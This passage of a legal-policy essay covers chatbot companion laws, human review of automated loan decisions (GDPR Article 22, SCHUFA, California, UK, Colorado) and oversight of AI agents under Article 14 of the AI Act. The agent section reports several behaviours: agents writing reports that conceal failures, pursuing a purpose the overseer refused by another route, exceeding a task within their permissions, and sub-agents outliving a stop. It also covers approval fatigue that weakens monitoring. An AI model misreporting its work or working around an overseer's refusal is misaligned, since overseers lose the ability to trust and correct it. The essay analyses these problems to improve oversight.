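The American companion laws generally don't cover AI conversations by email, and extending them would not be simple. A reminder every three hours makes sense in a chat session, but an exchange of four emails may take a fortnight, and it would be unclear when the three hours began. A notice in every message would serve the same purpose.

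### The case for narrow rules

Supporters of these laws can argue that a rule should fit the harm it addresses, so when the danger comes from what a chatbot says to a vulnerable person over weeks or months, the conversation is the natural place for a safeguard. SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Senator Steve Padilla's office makes a similar case for the toy ban in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, citing researchers who found that AI toys would discuss sexually explicit topics at length.

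Such duties are also easy to check. An investigator can open a test account in a child's name, keep chatting and see whether the reminder appears. Checking whether a company has "effective" oversight, as Article 14 requires, takes far more judgement.

Both governors have objected to broader rules. In November 2026 Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required all generative AI systems to warn users about inaccuracy. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) quotes her criticism of the bill's "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". Her reasons included free-speech concerns about art and fiction, and technology companies had lobbied against the bill, so the veto is only partly evidence for narrow drafting. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that he thought would in effect ban chatbots for minors. A California Legislature analysis quotes his promise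 to build on SB 243 instead. A year later he signed the toy ban. The Reason Foundation had opposed it in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) because it applies regardless of a manufacturer's safety measures.

California's definition is narrow but may not be clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* expects continuing uncertainty about general-purpose products, such as whether a customer's repeated conversations with a chatbot amount to a "sustained" relationship. A list of named products would be clearer, but companies could escape it by changing a product's name or design. California instead describes what a chatbot can do, which is harder to evade but also harder to apply.

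### Deliberate limits and accidental gaps

Lawmakers chose to leave out many of the cases these laws miss, so someone who wants these limits changed has to argue that the policy is wrong. The exclusions for customer service and simple speakers are written into the text, as are New York's "personal use" condition and California's revenue threshold for audits. The restaurant call is another such case, because a law about emotional dependence has little reason to cover a table booking, and other laws can deal with deceptive calls.

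Other gaps look accidental. Nothing suggests that New York's legislators considered whether a teenager who answers a phone is a "user", or that California's considered what happens when an app company's supplier changes the model. These problems come from picturing one company, one product and one person at a screen. A definition or a contract could fix them without changing the policy.

For the first six months of 2027, California's companion laws will apparently require no break reminders for children, even in ordinary chat products, for which the legislature wrote the requirement. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards minors without setting a date, so under California's usual rule the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement duties start on 1 July.

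## Who reviews decisions in an automated pipeline?

A chatbot law can rely on the user to read a notice. When software refuses a loan, the applicant sees only the result, so requirements in privacy and consumer laws depend on whether a person took part in the decision or will review it afterwards.

Suppose Ana applies online for a €5,000 loan. A data supplier sends her payment history to a scoring company, whose model gives her a score of 540, and the company returns the score to the lender through an API. The lender's software refuses every application that scores below 600, a threshold someone at the lender chose, and another program emails Ana the refusal. The whole process takes a few seconds, and nobody looks at her file.

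The law could require a person at any of these steps, but each choice has a drawback. An employee of the data supplier can correct a record of a debt that isn't Ana's but cannot decide on the loan. The scoring company can explain her score of 540 but cannot lend her money. The lender can approve the loan, but its staff may not know why she scored 540.

### A decision "based solely on automated processing"

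Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers Ana's case. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A lender can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

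Human review therefore has two roles under the UK's version of the GDPR. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local-government technology office, LOTI, distinguishes them. Review before the decision can take it outside the special rules, because the decision is no longer "solely" automated. Review afterwards is one of the safeguards that those rules require. The first role assumes that the pipeline pauses before the refusal goes out, while the second assumes only that the lender can reverse the refusal.

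The European Commission tried to change Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the new text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later article *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped the change. The AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026 came from the other half of the package. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) said in June that the two halves had "diverged sharply". Article 22 therefore appears to keep its original wording.

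### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a pipeline much like Ana's in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

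The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on that score.

The Court held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. The article applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, so it met the requirement of solely automated processing. On the score's effects, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

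The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's step counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant, and the bank generally could not explain it because it lacked the information. The Court closed this gap by treating the step that settles the outcome as the decision, whatever the formal role of the company that performs it. In Ana's pipeline, that step is the score of 540, if the lender almost always follows its threshold.

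The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the applicant never objects. It left the German court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

### What suppliers still do not know

The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, reads the judgment as extending Article 22 to service providers that generate scores. But a provider may be unable to tell when Article 22 applies to it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders used it. If one bank refuses every applicant who scores below 600 and another has staff who often overrule the score, the same score may be a decision at the first bank and only information at the second. The provider can ask in its contracts how banks use the score, but it cannot see what happens to each applicant.

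The Court also did not say how strong the reliance has to be. Its ruling is easy to apply when a bank refuses low scorers in "almost all cases", but would be harder to apply to a bank that refuses 70 per cent of them.

It is also unclear which of Article 22's exceptions a supplier can use. Ana has no contract with the scoring company, but the article refers to a contract with "a data controller", so one could argue that her prospective contract with the lender is enough. The Court did not have to decide this.

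Even with a valid exception, human intervention at the scoring company would give Ana only part of what she wants. A reviewer there could remove a wrong debt and recalculate the score, but only the lender could reopen the application. The data supplier's list of missed payments is harder to call a decision because it does not evaluate anyone, although an error in it may have caused the refusal.

### California, Britain and Colorado

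Newer laws say more about what the person has to do. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) regulates automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, which it defines as technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a business that uses an output to make a decision without human involvement is substantially replacing it. Human involvement requires a reviewer who:

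- knows how to interpret and use the output;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

If the lender's reviewer does all this before Ana's refusal goes out, the software is not ADMT for that decision. Otherwise, the lender must tell her in advance how it will use the software. It must also either let her opt out or let her appeal to a person who can overturn the decision and must consider any information she provides.

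The CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) was broader than the final rules because it also covered technology whose output was "a key factor" in a person's decision. The draft would have covered a lender whose staff relied heavily on scores, but the final rules don't if the staff meet the three conditions. When commenters asked for a clearer threshold, the CPPA answered that the definition already provided criteria.

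Many loans may fall outside California's rules. The law firm Wyrick Robbins notes in *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision Making Technology Regulations* that the underlying statute exempts personal information covered by a federal financial-privacy law. Capco disagrees in *California's new automated decisionmaking technology rules*, arguing that lenders cannot rely on that exemption because the regulations expressly cover financial decisions. Wyrick Robbins' reading looks stronger, since a regulation cannot normally remove an exemption in the statute.

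The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The words "in the taking" suggest that a decision still counts as solely automated if a person reviews it only afterwards. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* calls the new rules more flexible and says they took effect on 5 February 2026. People still have rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

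The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that, under draft guidance from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), it must be active and not tokenistic. In an insurance example from the ICO's *What is ADM*, the risk score is profiling, and setting a premium from that score without meaningful human involvement is the automated decision. This suggests that the decision on Ana's loan is made when the lender applies its threshold, not when the score is produced, which is one step later than in SCHUFA. But the ICO also proposes an "expansive" meaning of "decision", according to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, so a British scoring company cannot be sure that it is outside the rules.

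Companies often misjudge how much their staff contribute to decisions made with automated tools. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* adds that many of them had described their tools as decision support.

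The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology whose output is more than a minor factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Ana's score would count even if an employee read every file. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that unlike California's law, Colorado's has no exemption for small organisations.

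After a refusal, the applicant can ask for "meaningful human review", which the lender must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, the authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also consider the available relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output". A lender can use its federal credit notice to meet Colorado's disclosure duties if that notice contains everything Colorado requires, but the law has no similar provision for the review.

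Colorado's law deals with suppliers more clearly than the SCHUFA judgment does. A company that makes a component counts as a developer if it designed or marketed the component for such decisions, but not if someone else built the component into a system without its knowledge. A scoring company knows how it markets its product, so it can tell whether it is a developer. If it is, it must give the lender instructions for human review and information about the system's limits. The lender, which can change the result, carries out the review.

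The phrase "commercially reasonable" could weaken the duty, because a lender with many refusals could argue that reviewing them costs too much. It may also be hard for an inspector to tell whether a reviewer who agrees with 98 per cent of refusals is defaulting to the system or has found that it is usually right. Testing reviewers with deliberate errors, as Spain's AESIA proposes, would help.

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the October draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) called some provisions "operationally infeasible" and asked that the obligations begin at least a year after the final rules.

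### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose the lender makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person spends two minutes on each. The work takes

10,000 × 2 minutes = 20,000 minutes ≈ 333 hours,

or about 42 full-time reviewers, each working eight hours without a break. If they can concentrate on files for only six hours a day, the lender needs 56. And two minutes is probably too short to analyse a score along with "any other information" that is relevant, as California requires. At 20 minutes a file, the lender would need more than 400 people.

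Few lenders would automate their decisions and then hire that many people to repeat them. Three other arrangements cost less. In sampling, a person checks a random selection of decisions. In exception review, the software sends unusual or borderline files to a person. In review on appeal, a person looks at a file when the applicant asks. The table compares these arrangements with reviewing every refusal.

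| Arrangement | EU, Article 22 | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every refusal before it goes out | The lender's refusals are no longer solely automated if the review is genuine, but the score may still be a decision | The refusals are outside the special rules if the involvement is meaningful | The refusals are outside the ADMT rules if the reviewer meets all three conditions | The notice duties and the right to ask for review remain |
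| Sampling | Decisions outside the sample are still solely automated | As in the EU | Decisions outside the sample are still covered | A sample does not answer an applicant's request |
| Exception review | Only files that a person reviews before the decision can escape | As in the EU | As in the EU | Refused applicants can still ask for review |
| Review on appeal | Provides human intervention, but the lender still needs one of the three exceptions | Provides one of the required safeguards | Can replace the right to opt out | Meets the main review duty if the reviewer fits the definition |

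Sampling is good at finding recurring faults. If ten of the day's 10,000 decisions are wrong and reviewers check a random 500, they have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the ten. Over five such days, the chance rises to about 92 per cent. At two minutes a file, this takes only about two full-time reviewers. Once they find an error, the lender can correct the rule that caused it. But on average the sample includes only one in 20 of the people wrongly refused, so it is unlikely to help Ana.

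Exception review would probably miss Ana too. Suppose the lender needs four reviewers to check every application that scores between 580 and 620, which is 800 files a day. If a stranger's debt has lowered Ana's score from 680 to 540, she falls well below that range. The software treats her application as a clear refusal because nothing in the score shows that the data belong to somebody else.

An appeal lets Ana supply the missing fact herself. If the lender refuses 4,000 applicants a day and 2 per cent of them appeal, five full-time reviewers can give each appeal half an hour. But a wrongly refused applicant may never appeal, perhaps because she doesn't know the data were wrong. A lender could combine appeals with sampling using fewer than ten staff. Under Article 22, it would also have to show that automation is necessary for the contract, or rely on another exception.

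### Do reviewers catch the errors?

All these arrangements assume that a reviewer who sees a wrong decision will recognise it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. Drawing on research into how people use algorithms, Green concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies require. Green also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift responsibility to the staff who use them, and proposes that agencies be required to justify an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The survey covers governments, not private lenders, and Green did not observe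 officials working under the 41 policies.

A later experiment resembles Ana's case. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. An unfair pattern is hard to notice when reviewing one file at a time, so this result also supports checking statistics across many decisions.

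Professional experience makes reviewers less likely to accept a wrong suggestion, but many still do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Reading an X-ray differs from judging a loan, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than a good system's would be. But the radiologists could see the image itself, which is more evidence than many loan reviewers get.

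By contrast, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff at a Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a recommendation when a technical fault had caused the software to show the wrong risk score, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff could compare the score with the caller's account and other records. This supports Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence, because a reviewer who sees only the 540 has nothing to compare it with.

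A reviewer can also make a good system worse by overruling correct outputs. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were largest in decision tasks. If a lender's model is more accurate than its staff, having staff review every file could add errors as well as cost.

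### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Defenders of human review can reply that it is meant to do more than catch errors. A person who loses a home or a job because of a score may reasonably want someone to listen before the decision is final, even if the answer stays the same. Review also lets people contest a decision with facts the software never had, and it gives the company a named employee who must be able to defend the result. Article 22 reflects these aims by pairing human intervention with the rights to express a point of view and to contest the decision.

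This reply is persuasive, but it supports some arrangements much better than others. If 42 employees spend two minutes on each file and never hear from an applicant, they do little for applicants' dignity and give them no chance to contest a decision. A half-hour appeal to someone who has the file and the authority to change the result respects applicants' dignity and lets them contest the decision. Accountability also depends on that authority, because a reviewer who cannot obtain the reasons for a score may take the blame for a decision that the scoring company in effect made.

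Appeals also have to be fast enough to help the applicant. Colorado gives a lender up to 30 days after a refusal to send the applicant the explanation of her rights. If Ana needed the €5,000 for a rental deposit due on Friday, she could lose the flat even if her appeal later succeeded.

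## Can a person oversee an AI agent as the rules require?

The software that refused Ana's loan runs the same few steps for every applicant, so the lender can decide in advance where to put a reviewer. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so they can differ between tasks. Article 14 of the AI Act still requires the overseer of a high-risk agent to have the same five abilities as someone who reads a credit score on a screen.

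*AI Agents Under EU Law* describes recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejection emails, and classes them as high-risk. Suppose a company's recruitment agent handles 40 applicants in one working day and makes 15 tool calls for each, or 600 in all. A tool call is a single request to other software, such as opening a CV, changing a record or sending an email. By evening the agent has rejected 30 applicants and booked interviews for the other ten.

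Agents already work at this volume in programming, where most of the data on human supervision comes from. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. The agents made about 2 million tool calls, or roughly 110 per session, so 600 calls would be five or six sessions. The developers typed one prompt for every nine calls. They had all agreed to publish their session logs, so they may not be typical users. Programming is also not usually a high-risk use under the Act, so while these sessions show how people supervise agents, they don't show how companies comply with Article 14.

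### Approving 600 calls

If the hiring manager spends 30 seconds approving each call, the work takes

600 × 30 seconds = 18,000 seconds = 5 hours.

The agent also has to wait whenever she is at lunch or in a meeting. If she needs to approve only the 5 per cent of calls that nobody can undo, which in this example are the rejection emails, she reviews 30 calls in 15 minutes.

The shorter time depends on the software marking the right calls. If it recognises 90 per cent of the irreversible ones, three rejections a day go out without the manager seeing them, or about 60 in a month of 20 working days. Marking calls by type is crude, because deleting a file is serious only if there is no backup. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

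The 15-minute estimate also assumes that 30 seconds is long enough to review each email. A rejection email will nearly always look fine, but whether the company should send it depends on the CV and on the 14 calls that came before. If the manager spends ten minutes per email reading the CV and comparing it with the agent's ranking, the 30 emails take five hours again, because marking reduces the number of prompts but not the time needed to judge each decision properly.

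### Understanding the agent

Under Article 14(4)(a), the overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limits and watch for anomalies. An agent's anomalies may not be visible in any single call. The opening post of *Article 14 at runtime*, a discussion on the European Commission's Futurium forum, gives the example of an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each call passes a safety check, but the three in sequence look like data theft. The overseer therefore needs to see sequences of calls, which many products do not show clearly.

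*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that ten provided detailed traces of their actions and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. The researchers relied on public documents up to the end of 2025 and did not test the agents, so they may have missed undocumented features, and some agents have probably changed since.

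A trace is also less useful if it consists of the agent's own account. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. A log of the actual calls is better evidence, but it does not show why the agent ranked one applicant below another. The agent's provider may not know either if it built the agent on another company's model. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act's disclosure rules for model developers are not detailed enough to give such providers the insight Article 14 assumes they have.

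### Approval fatigue

Article 14(4)(b) deals with automation bias. With agents, this bias often takes the form of approval fatigue, in which people who face many permission prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in the same article, for which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The share who refused was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5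 per cent after 50 or more prompts. If the hiring manager had to approve all 600 calls in one sitting, 550 of them would come after the fiftieth.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. But even if people protecting their own files caught four times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss nearly half.

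Knowing about the danger may not help much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who knew of none. The sample was not representative, and perhaps heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the result still gives some reason to doubt a provision that relies on awareness.

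Some users let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. The paper attributes this to the number of prompts users would otherwise face, which can reach hundreds in a session.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* connects such findings to the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in. The paper argues that overseeing agents erodes the skills it requires. It is a position paper that reviews other research, much of it on earlier kinds of automation, so its claim that overseers' skills decline over the long term is plausible but not established.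 It also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on user approvals, a tired user's careless "yes" counts as a success, and the agent may learn to write confident summaries that people approve without checking.

There is some evidence that experienced users change how they supervise agents instead of giving up supervision. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic researchers report that new users use fully automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

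Correcting an agent after it acts works well for code. The developers in Baumann and colleagues' data interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns, but corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure afterwards in 45.7 per cent. Bad code usually sits in a draft until someone accepts it, so a late correction is often good enough. When an agent wrongly rejects an applicant by email, a late correction comes after the applicant has read the email.

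### Interpreting outputs, including those nobody sees

Article 14(4)(c) is about interpreting the system's output, which for an agent could mean the final report, the 30 emails or all 600 calls. The calls are the most complete record but the hardest to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run a Python set-up script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A prompt from the recruitment agent might read "set record 4471 to status 3".

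*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that previews of changes and summaries of plans give users the most information, but most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. The display seems to matter, because in Anthropic's figures users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, although plans may simply contain more to disagree with. A plan also covers only what the agent intends to do, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites a study in which experienced developers wrongly treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

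The problem is worse when agents delegate to each other. Suppose one agent extracts the facts from each CV, a second summarises them, a third scores the summary and a fourth writes the email. The manager sees only the email. If every step is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all four steps are right for

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 81 per cent

of applicants. About seven of the 40 then have an error somewhere in their file, and a perfectly worded email gives no hint of it. Real errors may not be independent. A summary that leaves out five years of relevant work will mislead both of the agents that come after it.

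Delegation is already common. In 48 per cent of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent handed at least one task to a sub-agent. Work can also pass between companies. Six of the 30 agents in the index supported Agent2Agent, a protocol for exchanging tasks between agents. Zhu and Cai point out that such a protocol lets opaque agents work together but does not make the delegation trustworthy. If another company runs the scoring agent, the manager can record its inputs and outputs, but not what happened in between. The same problem arose with SCHUFA, except that a bank chooses its credit agency beforehand, while an agent may pick a helper during the task.

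A provider can save every intermediate output and link each rejection to the CV passages behind it. These records would help an applicant who complains, but they would not mean that anyone had read the outputs before the rejection email went out.

### Overriding and reversing

Of the options in Article 14(4)(d), disregarding an output is no help once the agent has sent an email.

Overriding an agent is difficult because an agent that meets a refusal usually tries another way to reach its goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes this as part of the design, and it is often useful. But suppose a manager refuses the agent access to an applicant's social media account because she thinks private life is irrelevant. The agent may find the same posts through a web search that she approved for another purpose. Her refusal blocked one tool call, but the agent is still pursuing the aim she objected to.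 For her override to work as intended, the interface must let her refuse the purpose as well as the call.

Whether an agent's action can be reversed depends on systems and people outside the agent. The company can restore a changed record from a backup. It can tell an applicant that her rejection email was a mistake, but the correction comes too late if she has already accepted another job.

### What a stop leaves behind

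Article 14(4)(e) requires a way to halt the system in a safe state. Suppose the manager presses "stop" after 358 calls. The agent has finished with 23 applicants and sent rejections to 17 of them. For the twenty-fourth, it has reserved an hour in three interviewers' calendars but has not yet sent the invitation, so the interviewers will expect an applicant who doesn't know about the interview. The other 16 applicants have heard nothing, and a sub-agent is still writing to former employers for references.

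Switching the agent off at this point stops new mistakes but leaves work unfinished and may leave a sub-agent running. A safer shutdown would block new calls from the main agent and its sub-agents, cancel anything they had scheduled, and then complete or undo the half-finished step. It would withdraw the agent's passwords and access rights only after that, since the agent may need them to release the interviewers' time. Finally, the manager would get a list of what the agent had done.

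Databases solve a similar problem with transactions, in which either every step takes effect or none does. Calendars and email services are separate systems with no such shared mechanism, so the provider has to write a cancelling step for each action, and no such step exists for a sent email. The effects of actions that can't be cancelled would also remain if a government, rather than the manager, gave the instruction to stop.

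Many products offer less than this. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Five agents, including two of the five browser agents, gave users no easy way to intervene between assigning the task and receiving the result. Some business platforms offered only a way to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A company with 50 agents might hesitate to use such a control when only one of them is sending odd emails.

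### Agents inside a browser, an office suite or a phone

A person who has a duty to stop the system also needs to know what the system includes. Zhu and Cai distinguish an agent's harness from the environment the agent acts on, but the two are harder to tell apart when a company builds an agent into a product that people use for other things.

If the recruitment agent runs inside the manager's browser, closing the browser probably ends its work. But some agents that use websites run elsewhere. ChatGPT Agent, for example, works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so closing the window may hide the agent without stopping it.

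An agent in an office suite may have no session to close. Staufer and colleagues describe six agents that can start by themselves when an email arrives or a database changes. The manager can halt today's run, but the next application will start another one unless somebody removes the trigger. Perhaps only an administrator can do that. Turning off the whole suite would stop the agent, but everyone would lose access to their email.

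A phone agent can operate other apps. If it schedules ten messages in a messaging app for six o'clock, the app will send them even if the user stops the agent at five. The app contains no AI and is only carrying out an instruction.

The Act's definition of an AI system does not settle these cases. The most sensible reading is that a halt must reach everything that can still act on the agent's authority, including sub-agents, triggers and scheduled jobs, but not the browser or the office suite. The provider would then have to deal with the six o'clock messages, which it could do by keeping a list of every job the agent starts. On platforms where customers build their own agents, Staufer and colleagues observe that neither the platform nor the customer fully controls or sees what the other contributes, so the two companies may have to compile the list together.

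### Does Article 14 expect too much?

*Regulating AI Agents*, by Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt, argues that Article 14(4) presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. In their view, the provision assumes that overseers can follow the relevant behaviour in real time, and that someone can halt the agent and reverse its actions. They call these assumptions naive. A kill switch triggered by a specific event works only if someone foresaw that event, and agents often work in situations that nobody foresaw. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and there may not be one after an irreversible action.

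Their point about reversal is hard to answer. Their point about halting is weaker, because only automatic switches require foresight. A person can press "stop" for a reason nobody predicted, as long as she notices that something is wrong. The main difficulty is therefore noticing, and the experiment with dangerous commands suggests that this difficulty is serious.

A defender of the Act can reply to the concern about real-time behaviour that the provider can add a pause before each rejection, as with the payment agent, and let the agent take harmless steps freely. This works for recruitment, where a day's delay does little harm, but less well for an agent that defends a computer network, because an attack can continue while the agent waits for approval.

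Another weakness, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt read the Act, is that providers must design oversight measures but nothing clearly requires deployers to put them into practice. Article 26 mentions deployers organising their resources to carry out the provider's measures, so the legislators evidently expected them to do it. A company that wanted to save money could still argue that it has no duty to do so. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models recognises loss of control as a risk, but it contains no specific guidance on oversight procedures or emergency stops for agents.

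### Setting limits in advance

Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can usefully watch every action, and propose that people do much of their overseeing before and after the agent acts, which they call anticipatory oversight. The person in charge first writes down rules, limits, values and the conditions under which the agent must ask for help. The agent then works within them. Afterwards the person reads the logs and the agent's justifications and revises the rules for the next round.

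The manager might decide that the agent can send no more than 40 emails a day, cannot open salary records, and must refer any application that mentions a disability to a person. She might also have it hold all rejections until five o'clock. Each evening she checks a few files, and if she finds that the agent marks down people who have changed careers, she changes the instructions.

Managers have long worked with human staff in this way, setting goals beforehand and assessing results later. But Baum and colleagues stress that employees pick up much of what their employer cares about from colleagues and conversation, and can be corrected when they misunderstand. With an agent, the manager has to state her reasons in advance, including ones so obvious that she would never think to tell a colleague.

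Baum and colleagues also note that the method can fail if the manager leaves out a rule, if the agent misreads or does not follow it, or if the manager misses the breach when she inspects the logs. Some of these failures are easier to prevent than others. A rule in the agent's written instructions works only if the model follows it, whereas denying the agent's account access to salary records works whatever the model does. For this reason, *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls for providers to restrict an agent's privileges through controls outside the model.

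Even limits of that kind control what an agent can reach, not what it is trying to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that an agent can stay within all its permissions and still go beyond its task. For example, an agent with permission to email applicants could ask each of them about their plans to have children without exceeding the limit of 40 emails.

People also loosen limits that get in their way. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Limits set by a company's administrator will probably last longer than those users can remove themselves. Users still see the value of limits. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called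 for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

### Checkpoints and existing law

Limits combine well with checkpoints, where the agent must wait for a person's approval before a consequential step. Staufer and colleagues found four browser agents that asked for approval only at high-risk steps, such as payments and logging in, but Perplexity's Comet worked without such approvals once the user had given it a task.

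Someone or something still has to pick which steps a person reviews. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described screening each action for risk as the only approach that promised both security and few interruptions, and found no product that used it. Three months later, Anthropic announced that an automated check of this kind would become the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. This removes most of the prompts for users, but a second AI system now determines which actions reach a person. An overseer under Article 14 would have to understand that system's limits too.

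Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to restrict an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start, and to define the points at which a person must approve an action. It fits agents more naturally than Article 14 does because it was written with AI agents in mind, but it is voluntary and carries no penalties of its own.

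Cihon, in *Chilling autonomy*, argues that existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime can already steer developers towards agents that allow appropriate human oversight. For example, if a company has to compensate applicants whom its recruitment agent rejected unlawfully, it has a good reason to buy an agent with a human checkpoint before each rejection. Providers then have a reason to build one, without legislators having to decide how many of the agent's actions a person should approve.

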